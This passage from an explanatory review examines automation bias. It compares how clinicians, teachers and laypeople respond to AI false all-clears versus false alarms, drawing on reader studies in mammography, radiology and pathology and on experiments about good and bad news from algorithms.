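Unlike silence, an alarm gives the operator a time to check and usually something specific to look at. A pilot can verify a fire warning by looking for other signs of an engine fire, but to verify silence, the pilot has to keep looking at everything the system is supposed to monitor.

Checking while an aid is silent also finds fewer errors per check than checking its prompts. Skitka's aid gave 94 prompts, of which six were wrong, so a student who checked every prompt would have found an error about once in 16 checks. Gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so catching every unannounced event meant checking every ten seconds. The flights lasted about 67 minutes in total, or 400 ten-second periods. If each prompt took up one period, roughly 300 silent periods remained, and only six contained an unannounced event. A student who checked once in each would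 have found an event about once in 50 checks. The real numbers would depend on the timing of events, but a person who checks often and finds nothing has an understandable reason to stop.

Operators usually have other tasks besides monitoring a machine. In their 2010 review of complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both omission and commission errors come largely from how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people move attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it.

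The eye-tracking results fit this account. With a perfect aid, pilots looked less at the gauges and spent more time on the ground search, 59% of their viewing time instead of 50%. A perfect aid needs no monitoring, so this wasn't complacency. Skitka's results fit less well. Her students missed more gauge events with the aid, but they didn't get detectably better at tracking the moving target, as they might have if they had shifted their attention to it. They may have just made less effort. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and compared the computer to a colleague whose presence makes others work less hard.

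Later reviews have put less weight on competing tasks. People can also accept bad advice when they have only one thing to do, especially if the advice is hard to check. Reviews of newer AI tools add other influences, such as the user's expertise and how complicated the AI's explanations are. The woman with the mole, for example, may have given the chatbot her full attention. She can't examine the tissue herself, so paying more attention wouldn't tell her whether the answer was right.

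### Asymmetry without good or bad news

In Wiczorek's experiment, students gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, whether or not the picture contained a threat. A red cue was therefore no worse news for them than a green one, but they still treated the two differently. This means motivated scepticism is not needed to explain why people might respond differently to an AI's alarms and all-clears.

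A better test of motivated scepticism would keep the answer the same and vary whether people want it, as Ditto and Lopez did with the saliva test. If people check "no sign of pregnancy" more when they hoped to be pregnant than when they hoped not to be, the difficulty of monitoring silence can't explain the difference.

Hope could also make people less cautious than Wiczorek's students, who stopped using the aid's all-clears when it gave too many false alarms. The students had no reason to want a green cue to be right, but a patient waiting for news about a mole hopes for an all-clear and might go on believing it.

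## What happens when an AI tells a clinician that a scan is normal?

When an AI wrongly tells clinicians that a scan is normal, it leads them to miss disease they would otherwise have found, even though they have no personal reason to hope for good news about a stranger. The evidence comes mostly from reader studies, in which researchers give clinicians old scans with a known diagnosis and compare their decisions with and without a computer's advice. False alarms also misled clinicians in some of these studies, and it is less clear which error misleads them more. Most of the researchers recorded only the clinicians' decisions, so we can't tell whether someone who missed a cancer didn't look properly or saw it and dismissed it.

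### Cancers that a mammography aid left unmarked

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers from British screening centres the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. It had made no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on 11. Another 19 readers later saw the same mammograms without the software. The table shows how often readers decided to recall the women with cancer for further tests.

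| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| No marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |

The aid may have caused only part of the gap for unmarked cancers. The researchers couldn't randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the unaided session only after seeing how badly the aided readers had done. The unaided readers also did somewhat better on the correctly marked cancers, where the aid should have helped, and they recalled slightly more healthy women. Either difference could be due to chance, but the unaided group may have been more willing to recall people. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

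The readers had some reason to treat an unmarked mammogram as good news. The software put about two marks on the average case, many of them on healthy tissue, so a mammogram with no marks stood out. All 20 aided readers had taken part in an earlier trial of the same software. In each set of 60 cases in that trial, one or two of the unmarked mammograms showed cancer and 6 to 11 did not. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer, and the researchers didn't warn anyone of the change. Five of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards said the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

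*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe. It argues that the danger grows as clinicians trust a system more, because a missing alert then seems more informative. Alberdi's experiment fits this, since its readers had learned to trust the absence of alerts on easier cases.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several causes of omission errors, in which a reader misses a cancer that the software left unmarked. She may stop searching early. She may find something suspicious and then clear it because it has no mark, although the instructions forbade using the marks in that way. Or she may gradually come to demand stronger signs before recalling anyone without a mark. Telling readers to search more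 carefully would help only those who had stopped early.

### Comparing wrong all-clears with wrong alarms

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of error on the same radiologists. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from people with lung cancer, and said whether each person needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the set once without AI and then three more times, at least a month apart, with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had in fact chosen the verdicts themselves, labelling four of the X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight from healthy people "abnormal", and giving the right answer for the other 78.

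The table compares the session without AI with the one in which the AI did the most harm.

| | Wrong "normal" (4 people with cancer) | Wrong "abnormal" (8 people without) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Errors with wrong AI | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Rise in percentage points | 30 | 35 |
| Rise in the odds of an error | about 18-fold | about 6-fold |
| Net share of correct decisions lost | 31% | 71% |

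Whether the AI's wrong all-clears or its false alarms misled the radiologists more depends on the measure. Both raised the error rate by a similar number of percentage points. The wrong all-clears had about three times as large an effect on the odds of an error, which are the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. But even without AI, the radiologists had wanted a CT scan for half of the eight healthy people, so they had fewer correct decisions to lose in that group. The false alarms led them to lose 71% of those, compared with the 31% of correct decisions they lost about the people with cancer.

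The odds are the least reliable of these measures because they depend heavily on the 2.7%. Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five of the six radiologists because one had seen through the cover story. Those five each read four X-rays, making 20 decisions in total, so a single miss would be 5%. The 2.7% is an estimate from a statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 16%. If the true figure were 16%, the odds of a miss would have risen less than threefold.

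Even if the two errors were equally contagious, only the wrong "abnormal" would lead to a CT scan that could correct it.

A newer experiment found a difference that doesn't depend on the measure. For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked. With the AI, the median reader's detection of the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. But the share of women with wrongly marked mammograms whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

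So the wrong all-clears did harm, while the wrong alarms on average did not. One likely reason is that some of the alarms were weak. The AI scored each suspicious area from 0 to 100 and displayed anything scoring at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her before seeing the AI's marks, but only two did afterwards. They may well have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. Bernstein's radiologists, however, saw the plain word "abnormal" and usually went along with it.

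Taib's team also tracked the readers' eyes, which measures checking more directly than their decisions do. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers take this as a sign of reduced search. But the drop is only about 6%, which seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had been finding. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

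The researchers advised companies to concentrate on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms, but not by displaying more marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. This advice is sensible for experienced readers who see graded scores, but it would be risky for a tool that gives only a verdict, given how Bernstein's radiologists responded to one.

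*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports an even more lopsided pattern in 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Pairs of radiologists read the mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. With the AI, individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times, rightly in 111 cases and wrongly in 57, and added one only six times. After the pairs discussed the mammograms they had flagged, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women than without the AI, but also 23 fewer women with cancer.

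These numbers don't show that the readers trusted all-clears more than alarms, because the AI gave them few chances to add a suspicion. It flagged 36% of the mammograms, while the pairs had flagged 59% without it. Used alone, it missed 118 cancers and raised only 15 false alarms. The AI came from the same company as the one in Taib's study, but here a mammogram counted as suspicious only if it scored at least 40. By that rule, the healthy woman with scores of 35, 35 and 10 would have had an all-clear. The same scores can therefore count as a false alarm or a correct all-clear, depending on the threshold.

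Clinicians catch some false all-clears. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study of children with brittle bones, counted 86 occasions on which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of those occasions, including 52 on which the AI had missed a fracture. But the count leaves out occasions on which most of them went along with the AI's mistake, so it can't show how often clinicians accept a false all-clear.

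Clinicians may not defer to an AI more than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader saw a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the opinion had come from the AI.

### Boxes around suspicious areas

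In one of Bernstein's sessions, the supposed AI drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an X-ray abnormal. It called four X-rays with cancer normal, and radiologists missed these cancers 20.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the equivalent session without boxes. This seems odd at first, because those four X-rays had no boxes in either session.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays. Radiologists who didn't have to hunt for the abnormality there may have had more attention left for the X-rays labelled normal. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times, so practice could have produced some or all of the improvement. Researchers would need to vary the order of the sessions to tell these explanations apart.

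Eye tracking gives mixed support to the idea that marks free up attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. So the effort a mark saves doesn't necessarily go to the unmarked parts of the same image, though it might still go to other patients' images, as Bernstein's explanation requires. According to the radiology society RSNA, the 12 radiologists were more accurate overall with the AI, even though they looked less at the rest of the breast.

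Bernstein's team also varied whether radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. The radiologists made slightly more errors when they thought it would. Their false alarm rate was 86.0% with a permanent record and 80.5% without one. Their miss rate was 33.0% with a record and 26.7% without, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a recorded alarm leaves evidence of the mistake, while one who wrongly agrees with a recorded all-clear can at least point out that the software missed the cancer too.

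### Whether experience helps

Experience seems to protect clinicians from false alarms, but there is less evidence that it protects them from false all-clears. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied nine radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Ten of the 20 scans included a false alarm from a commercial AI. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that the falsely flagged vessel was normal in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

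Kim's study did not test what happens when the AI wrongly calls a scan normal, but the radiologists' comments suggest that they might not have been on guard against such errors. Many assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss as few aneurysms as possible, and showed little concern about any it did miss. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

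For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram looked.

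The very experienced radiologists therefore still lost a lot of accuracy. The comparison may exaggerate the loss, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, handled false marks well but missed many of the cancers the AI had left unmarked. Expertise may help less with an all-clear because an all-clear, unlike a false mark, gives the reader no particular spot to examine.

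A wrong AI answer can also change what a clinician does about an image even when she rates it correctly, so a study that records only ratings would miss this effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave wrong AI estimates of cancer risk to radiology residents (doctors in specialist training). In 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct BI-RADS category, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

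### When the AI repeats the clinician's own mistake

The studies so far mostly concern clinicians who might have been right without the AI. An AI can also wrongly call a scan normal after the clinician has already made the same mistake, which researchers call false confirmation. In that case, the AI's error has no effect that a reader study would usually measure.

It is closely related to premature closure, accepting a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cite earlier research that found premature closure to be the most common reasoning error in medicine. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist who sees a smooth, round mass in a young woman's breast, calls it benign and orders no further tests. The mass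 is a rare malignant tumour. If an AI had also called it benign, the radiologist would have had even less reason to order a test.

Satisfaction of search is a different error, in which someone finds one abnormality and then overlooks another. It might explain some of the cancers that Alberdi's readers missed when the software had marked the wrong part of the breast. It can't explain why they missed even more when there were no marks, because the software had given them nothing to find. Kim and colleagues noted that very experienced radiologists tended instead to look more carefully for further aneurysms after finding one.

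Rosbach and colleagues tested for false confirmation with 28 pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Genetic tests need enough tumour in the sample, so if a pathologist overestimates the amount, the test may give a negative result even though the tumour has a mutation.

The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. When both estimates were wrong in the same direction and close together, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had 0.25. When they were further apart, the AI's had a weight of 0.43 and the expert's had 0.47. Experts also rated their confidence higher when the AI was close to their own mistaken estimate, at 3.9 out of 5 instead of 3.2.

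The confidence ratings are more convincing than the weights, because it is hard to determine with a model which of two close estimates the expert followed. The researchers also analysed only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, so they left out any expert who noticed the shared mistake and corrected it. The experiment therefore shows that agreement with a wrong AI is associated with higher confidence, but it provides little evidence of how often that agreement stops people from correcting themselves.

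Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections and then saw an AI's opinion. When the AI agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis, the physician almost never changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. Some of these physicians would presumably have kept their diagnosis without any AI, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the AI's agreement caused.

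Automation bias appears much milder when measured by counting changed answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 estimates of tumour cells to see whether the AI had moved the expert across a 25% threshold. It had done so 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and overturning a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases give the paper's automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate excludes experts who were already on the wrong side of the threshold and stayed there after the AI agreed with them.

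A study of radiology residents suggests that an all-clear from an AI often raises confidence without changing the answer. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten residents rate mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later, they saw their ratings again alongside the AI's output and could revise them. Their confidence rose in 372 of the 2,230 readings and fell in 57.

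In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but not their rating. They attributed 271 of these changes to trusting the AI over their first judgment, and only 18 to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. By subtraction, 200 of the 325 changes came after the AI had reported no findings. The study didn't track eye movements, so the residents may have looked at the images again, but for most of the changes they didn't cite anything in the image as their reason. Seeing a mammogram for the second time could also have made them more confident, and the study had no second reading without AI to rule this out.

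When the residents changed a rating, they usually moved it towards the AI's assessment. After a report of no findings, they lowered 67 ratings and raised 12. After a report of high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered three. They changed 20% of ratings after a report of high suspicion but only 5% after a report of no findings, probably because they already thought that most of the breasts the AI cleared were harmless. If so, an all-clear mainly makes clinicians surer of a view they already hold, which is useful when they are right but makes their mistakes harder to correct.

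### Which results get a second look

Hospitals can build the same asymmetry into their rules. In the Swedish screening programme that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. If neither did, she got a letter saying she was healthy.

The original screening records show that this discussion could correct false alarms but not missed cancers. The first two readers had flagged 17 of the 379 healthy women, and 11 of them were cleared in the discussion. They had also flagged 241 of the 379 women with cancer, nine of whom were wrongly cleared. The other 138 women with cancer were not flagged, so their scans were never discussed. The researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within two years of the mammogram, so some of these tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time.

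Rereading cleared mammograms would find some of these cancers, but it would also flag more healthy women. When the study's radiologists reread the whole sample without AI, they flagged 318 of the women with cancer, 77 more than the original readers had. They also flagged 126 of the healthy women, up from 17. The researchers think the radiologists became more suspicious as they gradually realized that the sample contained a lot of cancer, so an ordinary review of cleared mammograms would probably find fewer additional cancers and flag fewer healthy women.

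The same reasoning applies to biopsies. If a pathology department required a second pathologist to confirm malignant results but not benign ones, the rule would spare some patients needless surgery, but the second pathologist would never catch a cancer that the first had called benign. Partial verification bias would also make the department's pathologists look more prone to false alarms than to misses.

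Radiologists can give an AI's all-clears less scrutiny without missing more cancers. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10. According to Conti and colleagues, two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, the trial doesn't show that it would be safe to leave unread the mammograms that the AI had cleared. A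 programme can also use AI to get radiologists to double-check good news. In Germany's PRAIM study, AI prompted them to reconsider some mammograms that they had cleared.

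## Do people believe an AI more when its verdict is favourable?

Someone who asks an AI about her own mole has a reason to want a particular answer, unlike a radiologist reading a stranger's scan. In experiments that compare good and bad news from the same AI, people mostly rate the good news, or the system that delivered it, more highly. Some headlines suggest the opposite because several well-known studies made a different comparison, between an AI and a human delivering the same news. Nearly all of this evidence is ratings, such as how trustworthy a diagnosis seemed or how fair a decision was. None of the experiments recorded whether people with a stake in the verdict looked for independent evidence about it.

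### Why the headlines mislead

In 2023, Piotr Gaczek and three colleagues published five studies comparing people's willingness to follow medical advice from an AI and from a human. The diagnosis was either good (the symptoms didn't require medical care) or bad (the symptoms were worrying and might require urgent care). People were less willing to follow the AI than the human when the diagnosis was good, but this reluctance was smaller or absent when it was bad.

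The title of the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad*, a summary of this research, suggests that people believe an AI's bad news more than its good news. That doesn't follow. Suppose two groups of people rate how far they believe a diagnosis, from 1 to 7, and give these invented averages:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| First group, diagnosis from a doctor | 6.0 | 4.5 |
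| First group, diagnosis from an AI | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Second group, diagnosis from a doctor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second group, diagnosis from an AI | 4.0 | 4.8 |

In both groups, the AI is 1.0 point behind the doctor on good news and only 0.2 points behind on bad news, which is the kind of pattern Gaczek found. But the first group believes the AI's good news more than its bad news, while the second group does the opposite. We can't use the gap between the AI and the doctor to tell which group we are looking at, and the abstract of Gaczek's paper describes only that gap.

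A chatbot user usually has one answer from one source. To find out whether users are more likely to accept a false reassurance than a false alarm, researchers need to compare how people respond to good and bad news from an AI.

Willingness to follow advice is also different from belief. Following an unfavourable diagnosis means seeing a doctor, who will check it, while following a favourable one means doing nothing. Suppose someone thinks that an AI's diagnoses are right 80% of the time and a doctor's 95%, and that missing a serious illness is nine times as bad as a needless appointment. By Meyer's rule for alarms, she should stay at home only if she is more than 90% sure that she is well. She would seek care after bad news from either source, but would stay at home only if the good news came from the doctor. This would produce Gaczek's pattern even if she had no preference about what to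 believe.

Gaczek's team found that the pattern was linked to how trustworthy people thought the diagnosis was. So people may have doubted the AI's good news, but someone reluctant to act on a diagnosis might also call it untrustworthy because of that reluctance.

### Health anxiety

People with high health anxiety, meaning those who worry a lot about becoming seriously ill, were even more reluctant to follow the AI. According to the American Marketing Association, they trusted AI diagnoses less even when told they were fine.

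Simple motivated scepticism predicts the reverse, because these people presumably want an all-clear more than anyone. Anxious people may doubt an all-clear because they expect to be ill and it surprises them, much as some people at Renner's second cholesterol screening doubted good news they hadn't expected. Or they may think a missed illness would be especially terrible, and so want to be surer before they do nothing. Either way, the people most worried about their health may be less likely to accept a false reassurance than people who are sure they are well.

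Gaczek's team also tried showing people "social proof", such as the number of satisfied customers who recommended the AI service. This weakened the effect of health anxiety on trust and made people more willing to follow the AI's advice. The American Marketing Association's summary recommends social proof to reassure worried customers. But customer satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI's all-clears are right, because a woman whose melanoma an app had missed could remain satisfied for months. If she recommended the app, she might persuade an anxious person to drop a justified doubt.

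### Loans, bonuses and job offers

Other studies have examined decisions about people instead of diagnoses. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people reacted when an algorithm or a human employee accepted or rejected their applications, including those for loans and memberships. The researchers asked what people thought of the company (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). Accepted applicants thought better of it if a human had made the decision, while rejected applicants cared less about who had made it.

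The researchers attribute this to people liking to take credit for success and blame others for failure. Someone accepted by a human can easily think she is special, but if an algorithm accepts her, she feels like a number. If she is rejected, she can blame either one. In one study, a country club accepted everyone who applied. When the algorithm had a cartoon face and the name Sam, people liked the club about as much as when a real person had accepted them. Telling people that a human was monitoring the algorithm didn't help.

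Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* reports that people were happiest when a human accepted them, less happy when an algorithm did, and equally unhappy when either rejected them. So they still preferred being accepted by an algorithm to being rejected by one.

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, reached a different conclusion about AI and humans in six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first two, participants imagined a dispute with a colleague, for instance over who deserved credit for a project. A human resources manager or an AI system then decided for or against them. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the decision-maker was fair, unbiased and impartial. The differences between the average ratings, worked out from the published coefficients, were:

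| Difference in fairness rating | 177 students in Asia | 421 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI minus human, after good news | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| AI minus human, after bad news | +0.72 | +0.53 |
| Good news minus bad news, from the human | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Good news minus bad news, from the AI | 0.89 | 1.51 |

People thought the AI was fairer than the human when the news was bad, but there was no detectable difference when the news was good. They also thought the AI was considerably fairer after good news than after bad news, which someone who read only that "people accept bad news more readily from AI" could easily miss.

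Choi and Chao suggest that their findings differ from earlier ones because of what people stood to gain or lose. Loan applicants hope to gain something new, while employees in a dispute may lose standing or resources they already have. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which participants imagined that they had crashed a car while working and might be fired. It fits the first two experiments less well, because those participants were competing for a job offer or a bonus, which they could easily see as a gain.

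The difference may come from the questions instead. Choi and Chao asked about impartiality and found evidence that people consider AI fair because they think it has no emotions. Seeming unemotional may help less when the question is how much someone likes a company.

The findings of Gaczek, Yalcin and Choi also conflict less than they seem to. In all of their studies, the AI compares better with the human when the news is bad than when it is good. They disagree mainly about whether people respond worse to the AI than to the human when the news is good, or better when it is bad.

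In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 Chinese seventh-graders to imagine losing four points out of ten on their mathematics homework. They accepted the mark more readily from their teacher than from an AI, and thought the teacher was fairer. The result is less secure than the number of students suggests, because the researchers assigned whole classes to each version of the story, and there were only four classes. A class that happened to like its mathematics teacher could have produced part of the difference. No student was asked to imagine a good mark, so the study can't show whether good news would have changed the comparison.

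### Accepting a decision without appealing

In a plain-language article about their research, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" bad news from an AI. If so, wrong decisions against people would go uncorrected more often when an AI makes them. That would be the opposite of what motivated scepticism predicts, at least compared with decisions by humans.

However, their participants could not appeal. They rated how acceptable the decision was and, in some experiments, how committed they felt to the company. The evidence about acceptance is also indirect, because it depends on a statistical model in which the AI raises ratings of fairness, which in turn raise acceptance. The researchers varied the decision-maker but not how fair people thought it was, so something else could explain why the two ratings rose together.

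One experiment did involve a real inconvenience. Students took a test of how quickly they could click on dots, and were told that an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice round unsatisfactory. They all had to do five more rounds, however well they had done. Students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round. Choi and Chao treat the scores as a sign of engagement, but the scores don't measure whether students checked the verdict.

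In Choi and Chao's last experiment, everyone read that they had been refused a bonus, and some people also read that AI can copy the biases of human managers. In their article, they write that people who got this reminder reacted the same way whether an AI or a human had made the decision. But the coefficients imply that people rated the AI about 0.29 points fairer than the human without the reminder and about 0.16 points fairer with it. The reminder therefore seems to have removed about half of the AI's advantage, and they acknowledge in the paper that some of it may remain.

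### Good and bad news from the same AI

Lee's master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), directly compared good and bad news from an AI. In the study, 238 people answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their own future investing, which were supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology, but Lee had made them all up. A randomly chosen half of the participants got positive predictions, and the rest got negative ones.

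People rated the positive predictions as significantly more valid, reliable, personal and useful than the negative ones. Each person was randomly assigned one kind, so the content of the predictions must have caused the difference. There was no reason to believe any of the predictions, so the people who received good news were misled more.

Lee's experiment doesn't separate the effect of wishes from the effect of expectations. Many people probably think they are reasonably sensible with money, so a prediction that they would invest badly was unwelcome and surprising. The bad result in the saliva-test experiments was also unwelcome and surprising, but those participants could retest themselves, while Lee's had nothing to check a prediction against.

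A field experiment in Germany gives similar results for trust, although its design is weaker on this point. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 university students in courses where each student needed a topic for a presentation or project. The students entered their preferences online. Some lecturers said that an AI would assign the topics and that they, the lecturers, would have no say. Others said that they would assign the topics themselves, and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. In fact, the same simple matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course.

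Students who considered their topic more favourable trusted the supposed decision-maker more, thought the process was fairer and were more satisfied. Whether that decision-maker was the AI or the lecturer made no detectable difference. The data on trust were about eight times as likely if favourability mattered equally for both as if it mattered more for one of them. This is moderate evidence that the pattern from Yalcin's and Choi's studies was absent here.

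Unlike Choi and Chao's participants, these students got real news that would affect them for a semester. But the researchers couldn't decide at random who got a favourable topic. They asked students afterwards how favourable the result was, in the same survey as the questions about trust. A student annoyed by the procedure might have given everything low ratings, including a topic she would otherwise have liked. A presentation topic is also unlikely to have upset many students badly, and Esch and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker might matter more when the outcome is very bad.

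Choi's, Lee's and Esch's results all point towards more favourable ratings after good news, but they don't all concern the same kind of belief. A prediction or diagnosis can turn out to be false, whereas someone can call the decision to refuse a bonus unfair without doubting that it happened. Lee's experiment is therefore the closest of the three to a chatbot telling someone her mole is harmless.

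### Teachers and wrong marks

People who review an AI's verdict on someone else may have different reasons for leaving it unchanged. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had already been marked 5 out of 10. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were right. For some teachers, four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

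The original mark was always three points off. This is how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair one, on average:

| | Mark supposedly from a colleague | Mark supposedly from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues emphasize the first row. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, they estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error in harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The label had no detectable effect on lenient marks.

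They describe this as greater deference to harsh AI marks than to lenient ones, but it is greater only relative to deference to a colleague. In the second column, more of the error remained when the AI had been lenient (1.8 points) than when it had been harsh (1.6). The same was true of a colleague's marks, by a wider margin. So the teachers overall corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones, and the AI label narrowed the difference by making them worse at correcting harsh marks. The researchers don't report a test of the overall difference, so chance could account for some of it.

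Closer checking of bad news is unlikely to explain why errors in the student's favour survive more often, if that difference is real. Every teacher already had the evidence in the list of right and wrong answers, so the experiment mostly measured whether they were willing to overrule a mark. A teacher might know that the work deserved 2 out of 10 and still not want to give a child that mark. Some comments support this. Teachers wrote that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and one mentioned a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she were held back.

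If the mark was too low, the student might go through her answers and complain. If it was too high, she would gain nothing by pointing this out, at least until she needed to know the material. So if the teacher leaves a lenient mark alone, it may never be corrected, whereas the student may still challenge a harsh one.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people interpret an AI's strictness as competence, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers answered questions about the grader's ability only after they had given their own mark, so those who had left the AI's mark alone may have rated the AI highly to justify their decision. The paper is also inconsistent. It reports that teachers thought the AI less able than a human whether it was harsh or lenient, but explains their deference to its harsh marks by saying that the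 AI label made the grader seem more competent.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people comfortable with technology are better at catching an AI's mistakes.

### An AI that agrees with its user

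Researchers sometimes treat an AI's agreement or disagreement with what someone already thinks as if it were the same as good or bad news. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose invented patients. Each person read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, supposedly an AI symptom checker, then recommended either the diagnosis they had chosen or a different one, and they could change their answer.

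People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded like a human or a machine made no detectable difference.

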